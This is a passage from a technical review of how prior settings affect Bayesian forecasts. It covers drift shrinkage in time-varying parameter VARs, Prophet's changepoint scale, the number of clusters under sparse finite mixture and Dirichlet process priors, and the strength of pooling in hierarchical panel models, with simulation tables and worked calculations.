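A prior on the drift can also be too loose because of its shape. The traditional inverse gamma prior on a drift variance has no density at zero, so it rules out an exactly constant coefficient. *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* avoids this by putting a mean-zero normal prior on the drift's standard deviation, which may take either sign because only its square matters. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) also aims to turn unnecessary drift into constant coefficients, and uses log predictive scores to compare several priors, including the inverse gamma.

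Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues recommend the opposite for the shared scale r, because they worry that a prior allowing r to be zero could lead a researcher to find no drift when some exists. Their simulations give little support for this worry, since priors with positive density at zero did about as well as the inverse gamma.

*Bayesian Inference in High-Dimensional Time-varying Parameter Models using Integrated Rotated Gaussian Approximations* (2020) provides evidence on how much drift a forecaster can safely allow. It repeats its forecasts of US unemployment, the federal funds rate and consumer prices with four values of the main prior setting. It describes the results as very robust, which is true for values from 0.000001 to 0.001. But raising the setting from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the RMSFE 12 periods ahead by 25% for unemployment and 39% for the federal funds rate. The increases one period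 ahead were only 2% and 8%, so a test at the shortest horizon would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

More elaborate priors sometimes improve forecasts only slightly. *Dynamic shrinkage in time-varying parameter stochastic volatility in mean models* (Huber and Pfarrhofer, 2020) lets the strength of shrinkage itself change over time, which slightly improved real-time inflation forecasts for the US, the UK and the euro area.

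### Grouping quarters with similar coefficients

A random walk makes gradual change more likely than a sudden break. *Fast and Flexible Bayesian Inference in Time-varying Parameter Regression Models* (Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts quarters into groups. Each quarter's coefficients lie near their group's average, and quarters far apart in time can share a group. The prior allows larger deviations from that average when shocks are more volatile, so the coefficients can move quickly in a crisis.

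The forecasts cover US inflation from 2000 to 2018 and use 50 variables at two lags, which gives 101 coefficients including the intercept. The table compares several models with a random walk forecast. An RMSFE below one means a model did better than the random walk, as does a positive gain in the average log predictive score.

| Model | RMSFE, one quarter | Log score gain | RMSFE, four quarters | Log score gain |
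|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant coefficients | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Random walk coefficients, separate drift scales | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Random walk coefficients, one tight drift scale | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Grouped quarters | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Drifting mean only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The drift prior can have a large effect on forecast accuracy. Of the two models with random walk coefficients, the one with separate drift scales had an RMSFE almost 50% higher at four quarters ahead than the one with a single tight scale. The priors also differ in other ways, but Hauzenberger and colleagues attribute the lower error to stronger shrinkage of the drift.

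Letting the coefficients drift improves forecasts modestly compared with holding them constant. Grouping quarters lowered the four-quarter RMSFE from 0.61 to 0.57 and improved the density forecasts somewhat more. The drifting mean (the local-level model with changing volatility) did almost as well in point forecasts without using any predictors, but its density forecasts a year ahead were much weaker.

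Hauzenberger and colleagues also tested how much drift to allow. Their prior on the drift variance is flat up to a limit of

$$c\times\frac{T}{K^2},$$

where T is the number of quarters, K is now the number of coefficients and c is the setting. These are the log score gains for the grouped model with 101 coefficients, and for a small version with two lags each of inflation and unemployment:

| c | 101 coefficients, one quarter | 101 coefficients, four quarters | Small model, one quarter | Small model, four quarters |
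|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.46 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.01 |

At c = 1, both models overfitted so badly that some log scores were minus infinity. At lower values of c, Hauzenberger and colleagues found the small model more sensitive to c. This may be largely because the limit on drift variance is proportional to 1/K², where K is the number of coefficients. For the same c, the limit is about 400 times as high with five coefficients as with 101. Even at c = 0.001, the small model's limit is about four times the large model's limit at c = 0.1.

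They also chose c for the main comparison by its log score on the same forecasts, so the grouped model's score of 0.48 benefits from hindsight. With c = 0.001 the model would have scored 0.43, still above the 0.37 for constant coefficients, but with c = 0.1 it would have scored only 0.32.

A second test varied the maximum number of groups in the large model:

| Maximum number of groups | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
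|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSFE, one quarter | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log score gain, one quarter | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| RMSFE, four quarters | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Log score gain, four quarters | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The point forecasts hardly changed, but setting the maximum at five groups made the density forecasts worse than the random walk's. Most of that loss came after the 2008 financial crisis, when the forecast intervals were too narrow. With a maximum of 30, the model most often used eight groups, so five was probably too few. Setting the maximum too high did little harm because the prior left unneeded groups empty.

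### Trend changes in Prophet

Prophet, Facebook's forecasting software, has a similar setting for the slope of a trend. According to Facebook's *Trend Changepoints*, the program places 25 possible changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the series and lets the slope change at each one. A sparse prior keeps most changes close to zero. The changepoint prior scale, 0.05 by default, sets the prior's width. As with λ, a larger value means weaker shrinkage.

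Facebook advises raising the scale if the trend is too rigid and lowering it if the trend follows noise, and illustrates the effect with values of 0.5 and 0.001. *Source code for zoo.chronos.autots.model.auto_prophet*, a third-party program that tunes Prophet automatically, gives an example search range between the same two values. The search is uniform on a log scale, and the range allows anything from an almost straight trend to one that bends easily.

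A user can judge the trend by eye, but for automatic use Facebook recommends cross-validation, which tests the settings on data held back from fitting. Raising the scale does not let the trend bend where there are no changepoints, and in ten years of monthly data the default places none in the last two years. A user who suspects a recent change has to extend the changepoint range or add a date by hand.

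## How prior settings control the number of clusters

A forecaster can group units, such as regions or firms, as well as periods. Each unit's forecast then also uses data from the other units in its cluster, which helps most in short panels, where there are many units but only a few observations of each. *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* (Zhang, 2020) uses a clustered model to forecast firms' investment rates. The estimated number of clusters in such a model depends on the prior as well as the data.

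### The cost of too few and too many clusters

Florens and Simoni (2025), in *Panel data models with randomly generated groups*, use a typical model. For unit i in period t,

$$y_{it}=\rho\,y_{i,t-1}+\beta'z_{i,t-h}+\mu_i+u_{it},\qquad u_{it}\sim N(0,\sigma_i^2),$$

where z contains other predictors from h periods earlier. The coefficients ρ and β are the same for all units, while the intercept μ and the noise variance σ² are the same only within a cluster. With 60 regions in three clusters, the model has three intercepts to estimate instead of 60. According to *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects* (2025), this also avoids a bias in the estimate of ρ that arises when a short panel has a separate intercept for every unit.

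In an invented example without predictors or lagged values, 60 regions have eight quarters of data each, and quarterly growth has a noise variance of 4. The regions form three groups of 20, with true average growth of 1%, 2% and 3%.

| Grouping | Mean squared error of the estimated averages |
|---|---|
| One cluster | 0.68 |
| Two clusters, merging the 1% and 2% groups | 0.18 |
| The three true groups | 0.025 |
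| Six clusters, splitting each group at random | 0.05 |
| Six clusters, splitting each group by observed growth | 0.33 |
| A separate estimate for every region | 0.50 |

A model with too few clusters averages unlike regions, which biases its forecasts however many quarters of data it has. Having too many clusters leaves less data in each. Splitting a group at random does little harm because each half still has 80 observations. Splitting it by observed growth does much more harm because it treats regions that happened to grow fast as if they were really different. A Bayesian model reduces this error by averaging over many possible groupings.

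The noise in next quarter's growth adds 4 to the MSFE under any grouping, so the MSFE is only 16% higher with one cluster than with the true groups.

### Fixed and flexible numbers of clusters

The simplest design fixes the number of clusters. The forecaster can fit the model with different numbers of clusters and compare the marginal likelihoods, but these are hard to compute for such models.

A sparse finite mixture needs only one fit to estimate the number of clusters. The forecaster sets a generous upper limit of K clusters, and the prior leaves the unnecessary ones empty. Each cluster's weight is the probability that a unit belongs to it, and the weights have a Dirichlet prior with a setting e₀. A large e₀ makes the weights similar, while a small e₀ puts most of the weight on a few clusters. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli (2017), in *From here to infinity*, show that with 100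 observations and K = 10, e₀ = 4 makes it likely that all ten clusters have members, while e₀ = 0.005 favours a single cluster.

How small e₀ must be depends on the sample size. *Model-based clustering based on sparse finite Gaussian mixtures* (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2014) builds on a theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen (2011). In this theorem, d is the number of parameters in each cluster. If e₀ is below d/2, the weights of unnecessary clusters approach zero as the sample grows. If e₀ is above d/2, the model splits a real cluster into near-copies. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues needed values much smaller than d/2 in finite samples, and *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation* (2015) sets e₀ to 0.001.

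A Dirichlet process has no upper limit. It creates the cluster weights by breaking a stick of length one:

1. Draw a fraction ν₁ from a Beta(1, α) distribution and break off that fraction of the stick. Its length is the weight of the first cluster.
2. Draw ν₂ from the same distribution and break off that fraction of what remains. This gives the weight of the second cluster.
3. Continue without end, so that the weight of cluster k is

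$$\pi_k=\nu_k\prod_{j<k}(1-\nu_j).$$

Each cluster receives, on average, a fraction 1/(1 + α) of the weight left over from earlier clusters. With α = 1, the first three weights average 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. With α = 5, they average 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, so the units spread over many more clusters.

The same prior has a simpler description in which units join clusters one at a time. Unit i starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i − 1), and otherwise joins an existing one with probability proportional to its size. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of clusters among n units:

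$$E(\text{clusters})=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}.$$

| α | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

Under a Dirichlet process prior, the expected number of clusters grows roughly as α times the logarithm of the sample size n. There is typically one large cluster and many small ones. If the true number of clusters is finite, the model tends to overestimate it, even in very large samples. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023) warns of a similar tendency in sparse finite mixtures when e₀ is very small, because their prior on groupings then approaches that of a Dirichlet process.

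A mixture of finite mixtures avoids this problem by putting a prior on the number of clusters in the population and estimating that number along with everything else. Florens and Simoni prove that in their panel model the estimate approaches the truth as the number of units grows, even if each series stays short. In a small sample, some clusters may have no members, so the data may show fewer clusters than the population has. The forecaster still has to choose priors on the number of clusters and on their weights and parameters.

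### Why a high limit is usually safer than a low one

In a sparse finite mixture where K₊ clusters already have members, the prior probability that the last of N units starts a new one is

$$\frac{e_0(K-K_+)}{N-1+e_0K}.$$

A high limit K on the number of clusters is harmless only if the prior is sparse. If the Dirichlet parameter e₀ is 1/K, raising K hardly changes the probability that the next unit starts a new cluster. With 1,000 units in four clusters, that probability is 0.0007 for K = 15 and 0.0009 for K = 30, close to the 0.0010 of a Dirichlet process with α = 1. If e₀ is fixed at 4, raising K from 15 to 30 increases the probability from 0.04 to 0.09.

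When the limit on the number of clusters is too low, every cluster ends up with at least one unit, and the probability of starting a new cluster falls to zero. Any remaining unit must join an existing cluster, however poorly it fits. No choice of e₀ can correct this, which is why the limit of five clusters hurt the density forecasts of Hauzenberger and colleagues.

Malsiner-Walli and colleagues tested high limits on the number of clusters, using ten simulated data sets, each with 1,000 observations from four groups. They estimated e₀ under a prior with mean 1/K. With limits of 15 and 30, the model found four clusters in every data set and misclassified about 5% of observations, the same as when they set the number to four in advance. The model also found all four groups when one contained only 2% of the observations.

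### Extra clusters may be very small

Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli compared sparse finite mixtures with Dirichlet processes, using equivalent priors on α and e₀. They simulated 100 data sets, each with 100 observations from two equally large groups. The table shows the average estimated number of clusters:

| Prior mean of α | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 | Dirichlet process | Observations misclassified |
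|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.44 | 17% |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.34 | 3.50 | 19% |

The prior on α affected the number of clusters far more than the choice of model or upper limit did. But the misclassification rate barely changed, because the extra clusters contained only a few observations. With 1,000 observations, the rate rose slightly more, from 14% to 17% for the Dirichlet process.

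Finding too few clusters was much more harmful. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli also chose the number of clusters with BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. With 100 observations, BIC selected 1.37 clusters on average, and the misclassification rate was 35%. These tests measure how well the models recover groups, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

The prior also changed the result in real data on the temperament of 93 children, where psychologists expected two types. The most likely number of clusters was four under a common prior on α with mean 0.5, and two under a prior with mean 0.05.

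### Noise and the spread of cluster centres

A model that allows more variation within clusters needs fewer of them. Suppose two regions have observed average growth one point above and one point below the overall mean. Let s² be the error variance of each average, and let v be the prior variance of the cluster centres around the overall mean. Under a Dirichlet process, the odds that the two regions belong to different clusters are

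$$\alpha\times\frac{\sqrt{s^2(s^2+2v)}}{s^2+v}\times\exp\left(\frac{v}{s^2(s^2+v)}\right).$$

The exponential term measures how much better two centres fit the data than one. The fraction in the middle is a penalty for having a second unknown centre, and the penalty becomes severe when v is large. These are the resulting probabilities of different clusters:

| Error variance s² | Centre variance v | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
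|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22% | 74% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7% | 42% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 27% |

When s² = 0.5, v = 1 and α = 1, halving the error variance has about the same effect as raising α to 5. A very vague prior on the centres strongly favours putting the two regions in the same cluster, even though it may look neutral. A forecaster who varies only α could therefore miss most of the prior's influence on the number of clusters.

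Frühwirth-Schnatter and Malsiner-Walli clustered real data on the number of faults in rolls of fabric, using four different priors. Under all four, a Poisson regression gave two clusters, while a negative binomial regression, which allows more variation within each cluster, gave one. The marginal likelihood favoured the negative binomial model with one cluster, so the second Poisson cluster was probably making up for variation that the Poisson model could not describe.

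Omitted predictors can hide clusters by adding noise. Florens and Simoni studied how income affects democracy across countries and found a single group, whichever prior they used, but found four after they added more predictors. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models* (2022) reports several groups when studying income and democracy, but its model also lets slope coefficients differ between groups and uses prior beliefs about which units belong together.

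A tighter prior on cluster centres can create extra clusters. In simulations by Malsiner-Walli and colleagues, a wide prior usually placed the centre of an empty cluster far from the data, so the cluster stayed empty. A tighter prior placed the centre nearer, where observations could be assigned to the cluster. With a limit of 15 clusters, the tighter prior gave five clusters instead of the correct four in six of the ten data sets. Fixing e₀ at 0.01 restored the correct number in all ten. The tighter prior then estimated the true centres more accurately than the wide prior, with a squared error of 0.137 compared with 0.167. A prior that adds unnecessary clusters may therefore still be worth using with a smaller e₀.

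### A test with air pollution data

White and Gelfand (2019), in *Multivariate Functional Data Modeling with Time-varying Clustering*, varied several of these settings in a model of air pollution in Mexico City. They had hourly readings of ozone and PM₁₀ (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 24 stations during 2017. In each month, stations in the same cluster had the same coefficients for temperature and humidity. The table compares the number of clusters that the formula predicts for 24 stations with the average number White and Gelfand found under a tight prior on the noise variance:

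| α | Expected before seeing the data | Found in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 5.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.15 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.05 |
| 1,000 | 23.7 | 6.32 |

Raising α a millionfold added only 1.2 clusters. Each station had about 730 hourly readings per pollutant every month, so the data largely outweighed the prior on the grouping.

The spread of the cluster centres had a larger effect. When White and Gelfand lowered the prior variance of the shared coefficients from 1,000 to 0.001, also a millionfold change, the average number of clusters rose from 4.75 to 6.90. They considered the widest prior unreasonable because they had already standardised the data.

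A looser prior on the noise variance generally gave more clusters, though the effect depended on α. White and Gelfand call the number of clusters somewhat sensitive to this prior in one place and relatively robust to it in another. Their data are a weak test because each pollutant has 210,000 readings, and even the tight noise prior carries only about as much weight as 200. The same prior could matter much more in a short panel like the invented example, where a cluster of 20 regions has only 160 observations to estimate its own noise variance from.

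The number of clusters also depended on the pollutant. When White and Gelfand grouped the stations separately for each pollutant with α = 1, they found about four clusters for ozone but 24 for PM₁₀, one per station. The shared groups in the main model therefore came almost entirely from ozone. A forecaster who groups several series together should check whether each series supports the grouping.

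### Measuring sensitivity to the stick-breaking prior

Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, developed a way to estimate the effect of α without refitting the model. They use variational Bayes, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. An optimisation routine finds the parameters η of the simpler distribution that bring it closest to the posterior. When α changes, the best η changes at the rate

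$$\frac{d\hat\eta}{d\alpha}=-H^{-1}J,$$

where H is the curvature of the distance measure at its minimum and J is the rate at which its slope changes with α. Multiplying this rate by the change in α gives an approximate new η, from which the forecaster can calculate the number of clusters or any other result. For data on mouse genes, refitting the model took about 30 seconds. Calculating the derivative took three seconds, and after that each new α took about a thousandth of a second.

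Giordano and colleagues first applied the method to measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. They varied α from 0.1 to 4, which raised the prior expected number of clusters from 1.5 to 15. The estimated number of clusters in the data stayed near three, but the number predicted for another 150 flowers ranged from 3.0 to 5.6.

The formula for new clusters explains almost all of that range. If the first 150 flowers contain three clusters, the next 150 should add about 0.07 clusters with α = 0.1 and 2.7 with α = 4. The existing data contain little information about clusters that have not yet appeared, so α largely determines the prediction. The same applies to forecasts for a new region or firm with no history. α can still affect these forecasts when the clusters among existing units are stable.

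In the mouse data, the main result was the probability that each pair of genes belonged to the same cluster. Varying α from 0.1 to 12 changed these probabilities by at most about 0.03. Giordano and colleagues then changed the shape of the distribution that generates the stick fractions, replacing the beta distribution P₀ with

$$\log P_t(\nu)=\log P_0(\nu)+t\,\phi(\nu)+\text{constant},$$

where φ is any bounded function and t sets the size of the change. The derivative shows which values of ν affect the result most, so a researcher can choose φ to cause the largest change. One such choice changed the gene results about ten times as much as varying α did, although the changes were still modest. The test of α had missed most of this sensitivity because changing α mainly alters the prior at fractions that hardly affect the result.

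The approximation was less reliable for genetic data on 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered bird in Kenya. The model estimated the share of each bird's ancestry that came from each of several populations. For one set of birds, an extreme change in the stick-breaking distribution nearly halved the estimated share from one population, which weakened the evidence for past migration. The approximation predicted this average change well, but it missed a large increase for one bird and overstated how much the estimates for another set of birds would change. Giordano and colleagues still found the derivative useful for choosing which priors to test by refitting the model.

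## Pooling and cluster settings in forecasts for many short series

Forecasters can also share information between many short series without clusters, by pulling every unit's coefficients towards the average across all units. This is called pooling, and a prior sets its strength, much as λ does in a VAR. If the prior allows only small differences between units, their coefficients end up nearly the same. If it allows large differences, each unit's coefficients depend mainly on its own few observations.

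### How much units may differ

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared ways of forecasting a panel, from a separate regression for every unit to a single regression for all of them. One of the methods in between is a hierarchical model, in which the coefficients of unit i follow

$$\theta_i\sim N(\bar\theta,\Sigma).$$

Here Σ holds the variances and covariances of the units' differences from the average. The model estimates both the average and Σ, and the forecaster chooses a prior for each.

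Pesaran and colleagues tried three pairs of priors on two US data sets. One contains quarterly growth in real house prices in 362 metropolitan areas, and the other contains inflation in 187 categories of consumer prices. They forecast one period ahead and re-estimated the model each time on the latest 60 observations. The table shows the MSFE relative to separate regressions, with the prior settings as standard deviations:

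| Prior scale for differences between units | Prior scale for the average | House prices | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.908 | 0.951 |
| 3.2 | 1,000 | 0.939 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.978 | 0.987 |

All three priors improved on separate regressions, and each did so for at least 87% of the individual series. But the loosest prior on the differences gained only about a quarter as much as the tightest one. The prior on the average seems to matter much less, since its loosest value gave the middle result in both data sets.

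It may seem odd that a prior still matters with 362 areas. The reason lies in how the model estimates Σ. Given the coefficients, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat\Sigma\approx\frac{\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)(\theta_i-\bar\theta)'+KS}{N+K},$$

where N is the number of units, K is the number of coefficients per unit and S is the prior's scale matrix. The prior therefore counts as K imaginary units whose squared differences from the average equal S. With five coefficients and 362 areas, the three priors add about 0.014, 0.14 and 1.4 to the estimated variance of every coefficient. If a slope really varies between areas with a standard deviation of 0.2, its true variance is 0.04. The loosest prior then makes the areas look about 35 times as varied as they are, which removes most of the pooling.

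The simulations of Pesaran and colleagues fit this explanation. Each unit's series depended on its own last value and one other predictor, and the units differed either in their intercepts alone or in all their coefficients. These are the relative MSFEs with 50 periods of data, when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means:

| Differences between units | Number of units | Scale 1 | Scale 3.2 | Scale 10 |
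|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 100 | 0.949 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Intercepts only | 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.972 |
| All coefficients, moderate | 100 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| All coefficients, moderate | 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| All coefficients, large | 100 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| All coefficients, large | 1,000 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.964 |

The prior matters least with 1,000 units that differ greatly, because the imaginary units are then a small share of the total and add little variance relative to the true variance. The prior also matters less when the predictors are at their means, because errors in the slopes then hardly affect the forecast. In the first row, the range narrows from 0.949–0.989 to 0.986–0.997.

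Pesaran and colleagues conclude that the prior on the error variance has relatively little influence. Their comparison does not test this, because all three priors use the same setting for the error variance. The conclusion is still very plausible, since that setting has the weight of a tenth of an observation and the house price model has 21,720 observations in each estimation sample.

Estimating the pooling strength more directly worked at least as well. An empirical Bayes method, which calculates Σ from the separate regressions, had relative MSFEs of 0.901 for house prices and 0.892 for consumer prices. A simple average of the separate and fully pooled forecasts had relative MSFEs of 0.878 and 0.895. For consumer prices, both were much more accurate than even the tightest hierarchical prior. Part of that gap may arise because the hierarchical model assumes the same error variance for every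 series, while the empirical Bayes method estimates one for each.

A hierarchical model can also estimate the scale of its own prior. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak, 2026) describes software that does this, built to forecast employment, unemployment and labour force participation in 189 countries. Each country has its own VAR, and the prior pulls it towards a global one. The overall scale of that prior has its own prior, so a poor initial guess should do less harm than it would with a fixed S.

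### A wrong count and a wrong grouping

Clustered models restrict the differences between units in another way. In the simulations by Zhang, 100 units belonged to four groups of 25. Each unit's value depended on its previous value, with a coefficient of 0.7, and on an intercept that it shared with its group. Zhang generated 11 periods and kept the last one to test the forecasts. The competing models make different assumptions about the intercepts:

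| Model | Assumption about the intercepts |
|---|---|
| Pooled | All 100 units share one intercept |
| Flat prior | Each unit has its own, estimated from its own history |
| Normal prior | Each unit has its own, drawn from one common normal distribution |
| Grouped | Units in a group share one, and the model estimates the groups and their number |
| Grouped, varying over time | As above, but a group's intercept can differ in every period |
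| Two-step | Units in a group share one, but a separate algorithm forms the groups first |

The number of clusters is a poor summary of these differences. The models with a flat prior and a normal prior both have 100 separate intercepts, but only the normal prior shares information between units. Zhang describes the normal prior as a limiting case with a single cluster, because all the intercepts come from one distribution. A poor result for a model with 100 clusters could therefore reflect the lack of pooling rather than the number of clusters. The model with time-varying groups can also forecast badly even when it assigns every unit to the correct group, because it estimates many unnecessary intercepts.

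In the simplest simulation, the grouped model with constant intercepts found 3.60 groups on average. A version that also let the noise variance differ between groups found fewer, but these two models gave the best parameter estimates on every measure. The low counts may partly reflect the design, which draws each group's intercept at random around 1, 2, 3 or 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In about a quarter of data sets, two groups should have intercepts within 0.2 of each other, and merging them does almost no harm.

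A rough calculation separates the cost of a wrong count from the cost of a wrong grouping. Suppose the four intercepts are exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4, the forecaster knows the coefficient of 0.7, and each unit has ten periods of data with Zhang's noise variance of 0.8. These are the increases in MSFE over a forecaster who knows every intercept:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Increase in MSFE |
|---|---|---|
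| The true groups | 4 | 0.4% |
| Each true group split in two at random | 8 | 0.8% |
| A separate intercept for every unit | 100 | 10% |
| A tenth of the units, chosen at random, in a neighbouring group | 4 | 12% |
| Two neighbouring groups merged | 3 | 16% |

As in the earlier example with 60 regions, splitting groups at random reduces forecast accuracy very little. Using the right number of groups but putting a tenth of the units in the wrong group reduces accuracy more than using no groups at all.

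Zhang's results on prior knowledge support the same distinction. A researcher can give the model a table of the probabilities that each unit belongs to each group, based for example on industry if firms in the same industry tend to grow alike. Zhang found that this improved the estimates and forecasts as long as the table was better than a random guess, even when it had the wrong number of groups. The model can still move units and add or remove groups, so it can correct the number of groups while keeping the useful information about which units belong together.

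Such a table is hard to fill in when the number of groups is unknown. Zhang's later paper, *Incorporating Prior Knowledge of Latent Group Structure in Panel Data Models*, instead has the researcher state whether two units probably belong together or apart, and with how much confidence. A further setting controls how strongly all these beliefs affect the grouping, from almost no effect at low values to a result close to the researcher's own grouping at high values. Zhang chooses the value with the highest marginal likelihood. The beliefs improved density forecasts of inflation for categories of US consumer prices when the data were not fully informative about the groups.

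### Clusters that do not force units to be equal

The number of groups should matter less if units in the same group can still differ. Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, use clusters in this way. A local projection is a regression of a variable's value some periods ahead on a shock today, with a separate regression for each horizon. It estimates how the variable responds to the shock. For series i at horizon h, the prior on the response is

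$$\rho_{i,h}\sim N(\mu_{s,h},\tau_{s,h}^2),$$

where s is the cluster that contains the series. The cluster mean μ is only a target for shrinkage. A long series mostly keeps its own estimate, while a short one moves towards its cluster. If a series is too short to provide any observations at some horizon, its estimated response there comes entirely from the cluster.

The model is a sparse finite mixture with a further prior that pulls the cluster means towards a common centre. A cluster with only one member therefore still gets some information from the other series, which limits the damage from having too many clusters.

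In simulations based on US data, pulling each series towards its cluster's common response roughly halved the average absolute error for short series compared with separate regressions. For long series, the error stayed within about 5% to 7% of that from separate regressions. Pulling all the series towards a single common response instead caused visible bias in the long series. In an application to 43 US price measures, the model found six or seven clusters. Some of the series had only 33 usable observations at the longest horizon, while others had more than 500. These results are for estimated responses to shocks, not forecasts, but anyone forecasting a short series would face the same choice between relying on its own data and relying on its cluster's.

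Clusters can also describe the shape of a distribution. *Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models* (Liu, 2016) forecasts the performance of young firms, which have short histories. Each firm has an unobserved level of skill, and the model estimates the distribution of skill across firms. A single normal distribution would miss features such as a few exceptionally good firms, so Liu uses a Dirichlet process mixture, which combines many normal distributions. Firms in the same component do not have to share a skill level. A further prior lets the data influence how complex the mixture becomes.

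In a model like this, very different numbers of components can produce nearly the same forecast. For example, a single normal distribution with mean zero and variance one has the same mean and variance as an equal mixture of two normals centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with variance 0.75. Their densities at zero differ by only about 2%.

If the prior on the components' centres is too narrow, the model will pull the most unusual firms towards the rest, and adding components near the middle will not help. Liu's density forecasts were more accurate than those from simpler priors on skill. Most of the improvement came from the flexible prior, followed by letting the size of shocks differ between firms, and then by letting a firm's skill depend on its starting position. Liu also proves that, as the number of firms grows, the forecasts approach those of someone who knows the true skill distribution,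 even if each history stays short.

The same kind of mixture can group periods by the shocks that hit the economy. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (Huber and Koop, 2023) splits the shock in a VAR into two parts. The variance of the first part changes gradually. The second part comes from a Dirichlet process mixture, so its mean and covariance can change abruptly between periods. The prior pulls the cluster means towards a common value, and the model estimates how strongly.

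Huber and Koop found the mixture particularly useful in periods such as the financial crisis and the pandemic. The results of a test of α in this kind of model could therefore depend heavily on the dates it covers, because a setting that prevents unusual quarters from forming their own cluster may harm forecasts little over twenty calm years but substantially in 2020.

### A direct test of the concentration parameter

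Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, varied α itself and tested how accurately their model predicted the answers of held-out survey respondents. The data came from 4,788 Americans who answered eight questions about AI in a 2024 survey. The model sorts respondents into groups and learns, for each group, how answers to the different questions depend on each other. The test predicted answers for new people rather than later points in time, so it was not a time-series forecast.

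With α at 0.5, 1 and 2, the held-out mean squared error changed by less than 0.03. Rafe and Das conclude that the model is not sensitive to this prior. But 0.03 is not small compared with the differences between their models:

| Model | Held-out mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One group for everyone | 0.675 |
| Groups found with the Dirichlet process prior | 0.530 |
| Five groups without links between answers | 0.525 |
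| Five groups with links between answers | 0.501 |

Adding the links between answers, one of the paper's main contributions, reduced the error by only 0.024. The test therefore rules out a large effect of α, such as losing all the benefit of the groups, but it could have missed an effect of 0.024.

The direct effect of α is probably very small. When the model updates the size of each group, it adds α divided by the number of groups to that group's count of people. With ten possible groups, the largest α adds only a fifth of a person to each. Any change in error close to 0.03 more likely comes from the search for the links, which does not always find the best solution and may stop at different points.

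The minimum group size had a clearer effect. Requiring at least 400 members eliminated the smallest of the five groups, which had 140, but did not noticeably worsen the predictions. Requiring 500 raised the error by 0.073, which removed about half of the benefit of grouping. The higher limit probably forced the model to merge the next two smallest groups with others as well. Those groups had 526 and 551 members in the full sample, but would have only about 420 and 440 in the 80% that Rafe and Das used for fitting.

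### Why sensitivity differs between studies

Pooling strength matters more in short panels, as the loss formula for a single coefficient suggests. In one simulation by Pesaran and colleagues, with 1,000 units and large differences in all the coefficients, the relative MSFE across the three priors ranged from 0.779 to 0.798 with 20 periods and from 0.990 to 0.991 with 100 periods. When only the intercepts differed, the range with 20 periods was wider, from 0.751 to 0.830.

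Some modelling choices can still make forecasts worse when the panel is long. Forcing all units to have the same coefficients lowered the MSFE by 26% in a simulation with 100 units, 20 periods and intercepts that differed between units. With 100 periods and large differences in all the coefficients, it raised the MSFE by 57%. A longer panel helps a model estimate the differences between units only if the model allows for them, so it cannot correct a clustered model whose limit on the number of groups is too low.

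Panel length alone also cannot explain the results. The house price forecasts used 60 quarters and still depended noticeably on the prior, while α had a limited effect in a survey with only eight answers per person. The house price prior counted as much as five very unusual areas among 362, but the survey prior counted as much as a fraction of one person among thousands. A study may therefore find little sensitivity because the settings it compares have almost no weight.

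The distance between groups matters too, but the relationship is not a simple one. Suppose there are two equally large groups with known intercepts, and a forecaster assigns each unit to the nearer one. With ten periods of data and a noise variance of 0.8, the errors would be:

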